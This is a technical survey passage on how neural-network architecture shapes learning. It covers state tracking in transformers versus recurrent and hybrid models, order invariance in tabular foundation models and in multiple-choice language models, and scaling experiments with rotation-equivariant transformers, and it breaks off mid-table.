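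Take the sequence 2 1 0 3 4 with modulus 5. The running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, because 3 + 3 = 6 leaves 1 and 1 + 4 = 5 leaves 0. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained networks on such sequences in three ways:

- With outcome supervision, the only target is the final 0.
- With a chain of thought, the network receives all five digits and then writes out 2 3 3 1 0, and each total it writes becomes part of its input for the next.
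- With aligned labels, the network has to output each total as soon as the matching digit arrives: 2 after the 2, 3 after the 1, and so on.

The experiments compared a six-layer transformer with two recurrent networks. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997, uses learned gates to control what its state keeps. The dense state-space model uses the update $h_t = A_{x_t}h_{t-1}$, so each input selects a matrix that multiplies the state. By the reported sizes, the transformer and the LSTM have about 4.7 million weights each, so neither has an advantage in size over the other.

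To find the smallest sufficient training set, the researchers started with 16 million sequences, or every available sequence if there were fewer. They cut the number by a factor of 1,000 after each success, then used binary search to find the threshold after the first failure. At each size they trained up to 15 networks, one for each combination of three learning rates and five random seeds. A size counted as sufficient if any of them reached almost zero error on unseen sequences of the same kind. The experiments took more than 200,000 training runs. Because only the best run at each size counts, the results describe what a well-tuned network can do, and a typical run would need more data.

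For modulus 3 and sequences of 2 to 20 digits, the smallest sufficient training sets were:

| Network | Final total only | Written chain | Aligned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | not learned | 1,200 | 66,800 |
| LSTM | 317 | 40,300 | 6 |
| Dense state-space model | 209 | not learned | 4 |

The gaps widen with a larger modulus. With modulus 5, the transformer needed about 1,700 examples with a written chain and about 2 million with aligned labels, roughly 1,200 times as many. The LSTM needed 68,100 with a written chain and 80 with aligned labels, and the dense model needed 10 with aligned labels.

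Ten examples can be enough because a recurrent network has only one step to learn. With modulus 5, that step is an addition table with 25 entries, one for each pair of a current total and a new digit. Ten sequences with an average of 11 digits contain about 110 labelled steps, and it takes about 95 random steps on average to cover all 25 entries. With modulus 100, the table has 10,000 entries, and the dense model needed 6,700 sequences, or about 74,000 steps, which cover nearly the whole table.

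The transformer does better with a written chain because each step then only requires finding the previous total and the next digit and adding them. With aligned labels, it has to combine up to 20 digits in one pass through six layers. The written chain is the harder format for the recurrent networks because they have to start it after the last digit, so their state must hold the entire sequence until then.

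### Learning each length separately

The transformer needs few examples when all sequences have the same length. With a written chain, modulus 5 and exactly 30 digits, it needed only 34. Mixing lengths accounts for most of the examples it otherwise needs, which suggests that it learns a separate method for each length.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this with a sharing factor. They divided the number of examples needed to train a separate network for each length by the number needed to train one network on all the lengths together:

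$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}.$$

$\kappa$ is greater than 1 if practice on one length helps with the others. For the transformer with a written chain and modulus 5, it was 0.28. The transformer needs roughly 30 examples to learn a single length, so nine separate networks for lengths 2 to 10 would need about 300 in total, while one network for all nine lengths needed about 1,100. With outcome supervision and aligned labels, the transformer's $\kappa$ was close to 1 or below it, while the recurrent networks' was far above 1. With a written chain, the recurrent networks' $\kappa$ was about 1.

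The same pattern appears when the training set starts with the shortest sequences and adds longer ones only after the shorter ones run out. With modulus 5 and a written chain, the transformer needed 2.4 million examples to learn lengths up to 10. There are 2,441,400 sequences of two to nine digits, so it appears to have succeeded only once ten-digit sequences entered the training set. With aligned labels, the dense model learned lengths up to 30 from 25 examples with modulus 5 and about 2,500 with modulus 50, matching the number of two-digit sequences in each case.

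Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested the trained networks on sequences twice as long as those used in training. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer never scored above 0.04 in any format. With aligned labels, both recurrent networks scored 1 or very close to it in almost every setting, although the LSTM failed at large moduli when its training data started with short sequences. Networks coped with longer sequences in the same settings that had a high sharing factor, as one would expect if both measures detect whether the network has learned a reusable step. However, the transformer's failure at double length has another likely cause. It follows the design of GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position, so the vectors for positions beyond the training length remain untrained.

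The low sharing factor does not depend on that position code. Ebrahimi and colleagues found similar patterns in transformers modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia, which encode position by rotating the query and key vectors. The pattern was the same for permutation composition. Mamba, a widely used state-space model, shared slightly more than the transformer but far less than the LSTM and the dense model. A Mamba update scales each entry of the state separately, without mixing the entries, so a recurrent state alone is not enough to produce a high sharing factor.

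### Non-linearities tuned to a single task

A network's biases also depend on much smaller parts of its design. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the non-linearities, the functions between a network's linear layers that let it represent more than straight-line relationships. A standard transformer uses a smooth curve called GeLU in its multilayer perceptrons and softmax to turn attention scores into weights. Teney and colleagues replaced both with curves made of short straight segments and let training adjust the curves' shapes.

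They first train several networks with different random seeds that share the same curves. The weights learn from most of the data and the curves from a held-out part, which stops the curves from fitting the quirks of one network. They then freeze the curves and train a new network from random weights, on the same task or another, so any advantage at this stage comes from the shape of the curves.

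The experiments covered eight small tasks, including adding four-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance, copying a list and evaluating nested arithmetic. On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the tuned networks learned two to three times faster than the standard transformer. Their accuracy also varied less between random seeds, and on nested arithmetic the tuned network learned the correct rule, while the standard one fitted its training data without fully generalising. For copying, the curves were tuned on lists of up to 15 items, while the weights were trained on lists of up to 10. The tuned network did better on longer lists than one with standard curves, but it did not solve the problem.

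The gains rarely carried over to other tasks. A curve tuned for addition also helped with adding reversed numbers, but many of the tuned networks did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they were not tuned for.

The gains on language were small. Teney and colleagues trained networks of 12 sizes on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The best tuned version predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) more accurately than the baseline at 11 of the 12 sizes. The gain was 0.6 percentage points or less at all but two sizes, where it exceeded 2 points. Java and Python code benefited more than English text, and curves tuned on one language dataset worked about equally well on the others. Replacing softmax brought no benefit. These results limit the claim by Goldblum and colleagues that one general architecture suits most tasks, since the standard transformer was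 close to the best design for language but far from the best for arithmetic. However, the networks were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues say the effects may vanish with more data.

A 2025 study, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by Teney, Jiang and colleagues, used a similar method to find where a preference for simple functions hurts. Multilayer perceptrons with ReLU tend to fit their data with smooth, simple functions. On image classification, tuning the curve produced something very close to GeLU and hardly improved accuracy, so the usual bias suits that task well. It did not suit four other kinds of problem:

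- On 16 tables of real data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and tuned curves closed the gap. In a table, a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly.
- When a network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, accuracy fell, and tuned curves recovered part of the loss.
- On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with both indicating the label, a ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. A different curve made it use the photograph more, though with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit.
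- On modular addition, ReLU networks fitted the training data early and generalised only much later, a delay known as grokking. Tuned curves largely removed the delay and made learning about ten times faster.

In the 2025 study, Teney and colleagues found that tuned activation curves transferred well between algorithmic tasks. They scored each curve by how close it came to the best speed or accuracy on each of 22 tasks. ReLU averaged 19.9%, curves tuned for one task averaged 54.0% across all 22, and a single curve tuned on all 22 reached 61.5%. Nearly all of these tasks combined two inputs by an arithmetic formula, while the eight tasks in the 2026 study were more varied and included brackets and copying. A specialised bias can therefore help on other tasks if they have a similar structure.

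Architecture can also change how quickly a network learns without changing the kind of solution it learns. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, trained one-layer transformers on addition with modulus 113 and varied only the position of layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a network's internal values. Of the four main versions, the one that normalised only the input to the multilayer perceptron generalised fastest, and the one without normalisation generalised slowest. All four learned the same kind of solution, which represents each number by waves of a few frequencies. A further version that normalised only the queries and keys had not generalised after 10,000 passes through the data.

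### Written steps, tools and scale

Most successful language models are transformers despite these failures, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives two reasons why the failures matter less in practice. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps feeds the results of its last layers back into its first ones, which carries the state forward. It can also often replace state tracking with a search through its input. For example, it can often find the value of a variable in a program by finding the last line that assigned it. This shortcut fails when lines depend on one another, as when a program repeatedly swaps the values of five variables.

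A language model that can run code can also avoid the problem, because an interpreter can execute the program and return the result. Scale helps too, because two million sequences of 11 digits come to only about 22 million tokens, while the training data of a large language model contains trillions.

The experiments of Ebrahimi and colleagues partly support this reply. With a written chain, the transformer learned every modulus they tried from at most a few thousand examples when the length was fixed. Without the chain, it failed on modulus 10 with aligned labels and sequences of up to 20 digits, even with 16 million examples. Written steps also take time, since the network has to run once for every token. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that for some problems a network with both recurrent and attention layers needs fewer written steps than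 any standard transformer.

Small synthetic tasks are good at isolating causes. The same transformer learned modular addition with one kind of label and failed with another, so its failure did not come from a general lack of capacity. The size of the addition table also explains almost exactly how much data the recurrent networks need, which would be impossible to check with ordinary text. But these tasks involve only state tracking, so they cannot show how much of a language model's error comes from weak state tracking. That depends on how often real text requires long chains of exact updates without writing out the intermediate steps. The models in these experiments also start from random weights, while a model trained on large amounts of text may already have learned useful steps. Ebrahimi and colleagues leave open whether the same data needs appear in code execution or in agents that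 interact with software.

### Language models that mix recurrence with attention

Many developers have responded by combining both designs in one network. These hybrid language models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones. The recurrent layers are linear, meaning each new state is a linear function of the old one, so training can process a whole sequence in parallel.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the layer counts of several open-weight models. The entry for Olmo Hybrid comes from its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

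| Model | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers to attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H, 56 billion weights (NVIDIA, 2025) | Mamba-2 | 54 to 10 |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI, 2025) | Kimi Delta Attention | 20 to 7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights (Alibaba, 2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 45 to 15 |
| Olmo Hybrid, 7 billion weights (Ai2, 2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |

NVIDIA has kept the design through several generations. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion weights, of which 3.2 billion are active for any one token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion weights with 55 billion active, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds models with 120 billion and 30 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five smaller hybrids, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, on 30 November 2026. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026),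 in *Complex KDA*, list further models from Z.ai, inclusionAI and Upstage that use Kimi Delta Attention.

NVIDIA uses Mamba-2 layers in place of most attention layers mainly to make the model more efficient to run, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). An attention layer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text, while a Mamba-2 layer stores a state of constant size. NVIDIA keeps a few attention layers because they can pass information accurately between any two positions. Ai2 reports that at 32,000 tokens, an attention layer like those in its Olmo 3 model stores 128 MiB. Limiting attention to the last 4,096 tokens cuts this to 16 MiB, and a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 MiB at any length. Some developers combine recurrent layers with this sliding-window attention and use no full attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context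 Linear Attention* (2026) points out that this keeps memory constant however long the text is.

Speed comparisons between released models are weak evidence about the architecture alone. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3.5 Super produces text 2.34 times as fast as a Qwen3.5 model of similar size. Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, and NVIDIA's figure includes gains from storing weights at lower precision and drafting several tokens at once.

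Ai2 gives a second reason, which is that the combination can compute things that neither part can compute alone. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, explain how a Gated DeltaNet layer tracks state. Apart from a decay factor, each step multiplies the state by a matrix $I - 2\beta kk^{\mathsf T}$, where the input determines the vector $k$, which has length 1, and the number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and then adds new content. For $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $\beta$ close to 1, the matrix is approximately

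$$I - 2kk^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two entries of the state. Without the factor of 2, the closest the layer can get is to replace both entries with their average, which loses the information about which was which.

However, a fixed-size state cannot store a long list, so Merrill and colleagues tested networks on short programs that needed tracking, recall or both. In the hardest task, the program swapped the values of five variables many times and then used one of them to look up a bit in a long list. The transformer and the purely recurrent network both got worse as the programs grew, while the hybrid remained almost perfect. Without the factor of 2, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at 128 swaps, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. They also proved that no fixed-depth transformer can solve this task at every length, assuming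 a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* argues that linear state-space models are no more expressive than transformers. This is true of Mamba but, under the same conjecture, not of Gated DeltaNet with the factor of 2.

Ai2 then compared the designs on real text. Olmo Hybrid closely matches the transformer Olmo 3 7B, except that it uses Gated DeltaNet in the three quarters of layers where Olmo 3 uses sliding-window attention. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its error on web text with 35% fewer. This is unusually good evidence, because the data and most of the settings were the same and the models were similar in size (7.0 and 6.8 billion weights). At the end of the first stage of training, Olmo Hybrid scored lower on code (17.1 against 19.6), even though the theory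 had used code as its main example. It overtook Olmo 3 on code after a later stage in which Ai2 also changed the data and the batch size.

Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models and fitted their error to the formula

$$\text{error} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If everything else were equal, the hybrid would need about 1.8 times fewer tokens to reduce the last term to the same size. The estimate depends on fixing the exponents. When Merrill and colleagues let them vary, the projected gap at a large training budget was $-0.042$, with a confidence interval from $-0.14$ to $0.06$ that includes no difference at all.

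In trained hybrids, the recurrent and attention layers appear to do different jobs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers help build the query vectors that the attention layers use for the lookup, both in models with Gated DeltaNet and in models with Mamba-2.

Better state tracking is probably not the main reason most hybrids succeed. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear leave out the factor of 2 that made the difference in Ai2's small tasks, and NVIDIA uses Mamba-2, whose updates only rescale the state. Long-context ability also depends heavily on training. After NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on software engineering with texts of up to 256,000 tokens, it scored only 33.5 on a million-token test. A short additional round of training raised the score to 81.0 with the same architecture.

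Siems and colleagues tested the link between toy tasks and language. They changed Kimi Delta Attention so that a single update could rotate the state, which lets one layer track any sequence of reorderings of four items. The new layer handled longer sequences better when tracking reorderings of three and four items. In a language model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, it did better than a transformer but about the same as ordinary Kimi Delta Attention.

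## Experiments on sets, tables and lists whose order should not matter

A network that tracks state has to follow the order of its inputs, but the items on a receipt, the rows of a spreadsheet and the options in a multiple-choice question usually have no meaningful order. A network that ignores their order should therefore have less to learn. Experiments on such inputs measure how much this helps, and what goes wrong when the order does matter.

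### Adding up handwritten digits

*Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016) describes an early test in which networks received several pictures of handwritten digits and had to output the sum. They trained on 10,000 sets labelled only with their totals. With three pictures per set, a network that received them side by side eventually did well without built-in invariance to order. With six pictures, which can appear in 720 orders instead of 6, invariance became crucial, and a network with a permutation-invariant layer exceeded 80% accuracy.

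Zaheer and colleagues tested whether Deep Sets could add up the digits in sets larger than any in its training data. They trained it on 100,000 sets of at most 10 digits, alongside two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, with about as many layers and weights. The test sets had up to 100 digits when the digits were text and up to 50 when they were pictures. An answer counted as correct only if it rounded to the exact total. Deep Sets did much better than the recurrent networks on large sets, and its errors on pictures came mostly from misclassifying single digits. With a 1% error rate per digit, the chance of misclassifying at least one of 50 is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%, which is close to the error they observed.

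A NeurIPS reviewer called the digit-sum experiment "a bit suspicious". In the text version, the Deep Sets encoder only has to turn each digit into its numerical value, and the model's built-in sum then gives the exact answer for any number of digits. The recurrent networks had to learn addition and extend it from totals of at most 90 to totals of up to 900. The result therefore reflects the benefits of both ignoring order and having addition built in.

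The other experiments by Zaheer and colleagues gave more mixed results. On recognising 40 kinds of object from points on their surfaces, Deep Sets scored 90% with 5,000 points and 82% with 100. A network that used pictures of each object from several angles scored 90.1%, and an ensemble that used a three-dimensional grid scored 95.5%. They also trained Deep Sets to estimate statistics, such as entropy, of the distribution behind a few hundred sampled points. A kernel method that also ignores order had lower error when there were few sets to train on. Deep Sets needed more data to catch up, but it could train on far more data than the kernel method could.

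### The three symmetries of a table

Suppose a table has one row per patient, one column per measurement and a final column with the diagnosis. Reordering the rows should not change the prediction for a new patient, and neither should reordering the measurement columns, as long as every row is reordered in the same way. Renumbering the diagnoses should renumber the predictions to match. The first two symmetries are invariances and the third is an equivariance.

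Researchers usually train a new model for every table, but a prior-fitted network trains once, on millions of artificial tables. It then takes a whole labelled table and some unlabelled rows as input, and predicts the missing labels in a single run without changing its weights. The choice of artificial tables acts as a soft bias because it determines which patterns the network's predictions tend to follow.

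Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known family of these networks in *TabPFN*. The first version turned each row into one vector and used attention without position information, so the order of the rows did not matter. The order of the columns and classes still affected the predictions because each had a fixed slot. To reduce this effect, Hollmann and colleagues averaged 32 runs with the columns and class numbers shifted by different amounts, and applied a mathematical transformation to the data in about half of the runs. Training had already included such rearrangements, and they predicted that a larger network or longer training would make the averaging unnecessary.

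The second version has a separate vector for every cell and alternates attention along rows and columns. This alternating attention is invariant to the order of both samples and features, which is how Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. The released network is not, because it also groups the columns in pairs and gives each group a position code, as Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. They compared it with two similar models, TabICL and Mitra, on 49 classification datasets. All three ignore row order, except that TabPFN v2 adds a marker to each row, which can be switched off without hurting performance. Reordering the columns could change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

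| Model | Order of the columns | Numbering of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2022) | Matters | Matters |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | Matters: pairs of columns and position codes | Matters |
| TabICL v2 | Matters: groups of columns and position codes | Matters |
| Mitra (2025) | Does not matter | Matters |
| EquiTabPFN (2025) | Matters | Exactly equivariant |
| TabPFN-3 (2026) | Matters: groups of three columns | Equivariant output step, but a learned code for each class number |

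### Building the symmetry in or averaging over it

Arbel, Salinas and Hutter (2025) built class symmetry into *EquiTabPFN*. The network applies the same weights to every class and predicts mainly by taking a weighted average of the training labels, so renumbering the classes renumbers the output in the same way.

They also proved that an ordinary network's inconsistency adds to its error, through the same kind of split that Elesedy and Zaidi used for linear models. Let $\bar f$ be the average of the network's predictions over all numberings of the classes, with each prediction translated back to the original numbering. If no numbering is more likely than another, the expected squared error is

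$$\text{error}(f) = \text{error}(\bar f) + \mathbb E\,\|f - \bar f\|^2.$$

Suppose the correct answer is "red", and the network gives red a probability of 0.7 under one numbering and 0.9 under the other. The squared errors for red are 0.09 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.05. The averaged prediction, 0.8, has a squared error of 0.04, so the inconsistency adds 0.01 to the mean squared error.

On 30 real datasets, the symmetric network, EquiTabPFN, had an average AUC of 0.8930 and the ordinary TabPFN had 0.8907, a difference that was not statistically significant. AUC is a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Averaging over several class orders and subsamples of the data raised the scores to 0.8949 and 0.8932, so a single run of EquiTabPFN was about as good as the averaged runs of TabPFN. EquiTabPFN also worked on datasets with more than ten classes, although it had trained on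 ten at most. The original TabPFN cannot do this because its output has a fixed number of slots.

Averaging predictions over every numbering of the classes is impractical even for ten classes. Biloš and colleagues made existing models exactly consistent across numberings with much less computation, by running the model once for each class to separate that class from all the others. Accuracy on their benchmark did not change.

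They also edited the trained models to reduce the effect of column order. Removing the column-specific part of TabPFN v2's position codes, or all the position codes in TabICL v2, left accuracy essentially unchanged. They call the result exact column invariance, which overstates it. The edited TabPFN v2 still depends on how the columns are paired, and ten columns can be paired in 945 ways. The edited TabICL v2 gives the same result only under cyclic shifts of the columns, which cover 10 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten columns.

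The same edit to the older TabICL v1 cost about 15 points. Training that model again from the start without position codes cost only 0.8 points, so the large loss came from how the original network had learned to use the codes. Biloš and colleagues retrained it in four versions, with these accuracies:

| | With column position codes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output layer | 82.9% | 82.1% |
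| Output layer that treats all classes alike | 82.6% | 80.3% |

Either symmetry alone lowered accuracy only slightly, but both together lowered it by 2.6 points. That drop is larger than the differences among TabPFN v2, Mitra and TabICL v2, whose accuracies on the 49 datasets range from 85.4% to 86.4%. Mitra has exact column invariance and does as well as the other two, so the loss is avoidable for columns.

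Newer models have only partly removed order dependence from their architectures. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) kept the position codes. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) uses an output step similar to EquiTabPFN's, but still gives each class number its own learned input code. It also averages over several rearranged copies of the table, although its benchmarks include versions with one, two and four copies, far fewer than the 32 used in 2022. *TabPFN-MT* (2026), which predicts several targets at once, averages up to 32 copies and reports "marginal but consistent" gains. The prediction that training would make averaging obsolete has therefore nearly come true for accuracy, but not for consistency. When Arbel and colleagues retrained the original TabPFN on about 11 million artificial tables, its predictions at the end of training still often changed with the class numbering.

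### When the order of columns or rows carries information

Column invariance can cause errors if a network applies it to each row separately. For example, a table about a balance scale might have columns for left weight, left distance, right weight and right distance, each taking every value from 1 to 5 equally often. The scale tips left for the row (5, 4, 1, 2) and right for the row (1, 2, 5, 4), although both rows contain the same four numbers. A network that condenses each row into a single code without recording which column each number came from gives both rows the same code, so it must predict the same result for both.

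Reordering the columns of the whole table does no harm, because every row changes in the same way. Reordering each row separately destroys the information about which value belongs to which column. Biloš and colleagues calculated that, with three yes/no columns and a label equal to the first column, this second kind of reordering limits accuracy to 75%, the same kind of limit as in the first section's four-bit example.

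The position codes and column groups protect against this problem. On the balance-scale data, removing the position codes from TabICL v1 cut accuracy by 44 points. Removing them from TabICL v2 had almost no effect, because its column groups still distinguished the columns. Removing both from TabICL v2 cut accuracy by 50 points on a similar artificial table with twelve columns, leaving it no better than always predicting the most common class.

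Mitra has neither protection and still scored 96% on the balance-scale data, the same as TabPFN v2. Biloš and colleagues suggest this is because Mitra never condenses a row into one code and its column attention can use the labels from the first layer. Mitra can therefore identify a column by how its values relate to the labels, regardless of the column's position. A design like this can be made exactly invariant to column order without losing accuracy.

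Ignoring row order also assumes that the rows are independent draws from the same source. A table of daily sales without a date column breaks this assumption, because the order of the rows is the only record of a trend. A network that treats the rows as a set cannot use that order.

### Language models and shuffled options

A language model receives a multiple-choice question as a sequence, so the options have an order even when it doesn't matter. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, measured how this order affects accuracy in five open models from 2024 with 1 to 8 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the tests. They ran each question with its options in every order, or in 24 orders if there were five options. They compared average accuracy with worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested.

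The drop ranged from 3.4 to 31.7 percentage points across the five models and four tests. Worst-case accuracy is a severe measure, since one wrong answer in 24 fails a question, and it is a poor guide to the error from a single random order. The drop shrank with model size but did not disappear. On SIQA, a test about social situations, it was 9.1 points for the Llama model with 1 billion weights, 7.1 with 3 billion and 6.9 with 8 billion. The experiments do not show how large the effect is in the much bigger models of 2026.

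Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM removes the effect of option order by replacing the position codes and the mask on later words (the causal mask), the two parts of an ordinary model that encode order. It gives the first word of every option the same position number, the second word the next number, and so on. It also blocks attention between words in different options. Without this block, the model could not distinguish the pair "Paris is great", "London is awful" from the pair "Paris is awful", "London is great", because both contain the same words at the same positions.

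They tested each change on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions with mostly four options, the results were:

| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| No position codes | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| No position codes or causal mask | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Shared position numbers for the options | 51.3% | 51.3% |
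| Shared numbers and blocked attention (Set-LLM) | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The second row shows that removing position codes alone is not enough. The third version ignores the order of every word in the prompt, which makes it perfectly consistent but only slightly better than guessing, since much of a sentence's meaning depends on word order. The last two versions ignore only the order of the options and recover most of the accuracy.

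The alternative is to run an ordinary model on every order of the answer options and take a majority vote. This takes 24 runs per question with four options and 120 with five. On ARC-Challenge, voting scored about 60%, slightly better than Set-LLM. Training Set-LLM on about 10,000 more instruction-following examples raised its score to 65.0%. Across all models and tests, Set-LLM with this extra training beat voting in 16 of 20 cases, using a single run per question.

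A pretrained model needs fine-tuning before it works with Set-LLM's new mask and position numbers. Fine-tuning took between one and four hours for each model and test on one high-end graphics processor. Egressy and Stühmer also had to evaluate the models in 32-bit arithmetic instead of the 16-bit format used in training, because rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added, and these errors accumulate from layer to layer.

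The method also requires someone to mark which parts of a prompt are sets. Egressy and Stühmer suggest using it for collections of retrieved documents, although they tested it only on multiple-choice questions. It would suit documents in arbitrary order, but it would discard useful information if a search engine had ranked them by relevance. A multiple-choice option such as "both of the above" would also lose its meaning, because it refers to the options listed before it.

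### One small network for each puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, relied on built-in symmetry to the point of using no training set. ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, unrelated to the science questions above. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must work out the output for a new input.

Their system, CompressARC, is a network with 76,000 weights. For every puzzle it starts from random weights and trains for 2,000 steps on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The network transforms random numbers $z$ into a complete set of grids, including the missing one. Training minimises

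$$\text{information in } z + \text{misfit to the known grids},$$

which approximates the length of the shortest description of the puzzle. The missing grid does not count towards the misfit, so the network fills it in with whatever follows from the simplest description it finds.

The network is equivariant to reordering the example pairs, swapping colours, and rotating or reflecting the grids, so it has no built-in preference for red over blue or up over down. If a puzzle's rule does treat colours or directions differently, that information has to come from $z$, which adds to the description length. The symmetry is therefore a strong preference that the data can override. In one puzzle, the correct colour of a box depends on whether it lies above, below, left or right of the centre. Four colours can match four directions in 24 ways, so specifying the right one takes at least $\log_2 24 \approx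 4.6$ bits. Liao and Gu found this table of colours and directions stored in $z$ after training.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses allowed for each. A U-Net, a standard convolutional network for images, solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles when trained only on each puzzle's example pairs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of symmetry, because the two systems also differ in their layers and training objective. Liao and Gu also used the training puzzles to design the layers, so the architecture reflects some knowledge of what ARC puzzles look like.

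*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, lists CompressARC as the third-place winner of its paper award. By then, the strongest systems had nearly solved ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained on text from across the internet, had scored 87.5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at more than $200 per puzzle.

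## Scaling experiments with and without built-in symmetry

CompressARC learned each puzzle from a handful of grids, and built-in symmetry helps most when examples are that scarce. With plentiful data and computing power, an unconstrained model may learn the symmetry from examples, so the advantage could disappear. Scaling experiments test this by training networks of many sizes with and without the symmetry and fitting a curve to their errors. The two main studies differ on whether the symmetry lowers the whole curve by a constant factor or makes it steeper.

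### How the compute exponent follows from size and data

Both studies fit the formula that Merrill and colleagues used for hybrid language models:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the error with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens, and $E$ is the part that neither can remove. A token here is an atom or a small piece of an object's surface.

For each training token, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about four. Training an ordinary transformer with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $C = 6ND$ operations. Other architectures have a different constant, so in general $C = \xi ND$.

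With a fixed budget $C$, a larger network leaves room for fewer tokens. At the best split, raising $N$ by a tiny percentage and cutting $D$ by the same percentage no longer changes the error, which requires

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The two terms therefore shrink in step as the budget grows. Combining this condition with $ND = C/\xi$ gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

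and putting the first of these into $A/N^{\alpha}$ gives the error at the best split:

$$L(C) = E + \frac{F}{C^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the compute exponent $\gamma$ is 0.25. Halving the error above $E$ then takes $2^{1/0.25} = 16$ times the compute, because it requires four times the weights and four times the data. The smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ has more influence on $\gamma$. With $\beta = 0.4$, $\gamma$ stays below 0.4 however large $\alpha$ becomes. An architecture that needs more operations per weight has a larger $\xi$, which raises $F$ but does not change $\gamma$.

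The exponent also depends on how a study measures error. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that squaring the error doubles the exponent, so an exponent of 0.25 for squared error corresponds to 0.125 for the error itself.

### Colliding objects and a rotation-equivariant transformer

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers to predict how rigid objects move as they fall and collide. A physics simulator produced 400,000 sequences of 96 time steps, each with three to ten objects. Each object's surface is a mesh of triangles, and each triangle is one token, so a scene has about 5,500 tokens on average. Each transformer receives two successive steps and predicts the position of every triangle corner at the next one. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity,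 transforms the correct answer in the same way.

One network was a standard transformer. The other, the Geometric Algebra Transformer (GATr), has this symmetry built in. Some of its internal quantities are groups of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions and rigid motions. Because GATr shares weights heavily, it needs about 61 operations per weight and token, compared with 6 for the standard transformer.

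The standard transformer also had built-in structure. It had no position codes, so both networks were permutation-equivariant and ignored the order of the triangles. In both, half of the attention heads connected only triangles of the same object, and a final step averaged the predicted motions within each object so that each object moved as a rigid body. The comparison therefore tests the value of building in symmetry to rotations, shifts and reflections, but not to permutations.

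Brehmer and colleagues trained networks with budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, trying several splits between size and training length at each budget. They fitted the formula with $E = 0$:

| | Standard transformer | Equivariant transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Size exponent $\alpha$ | 0.909 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent $\beta$ | 0.379 | 0.734 |
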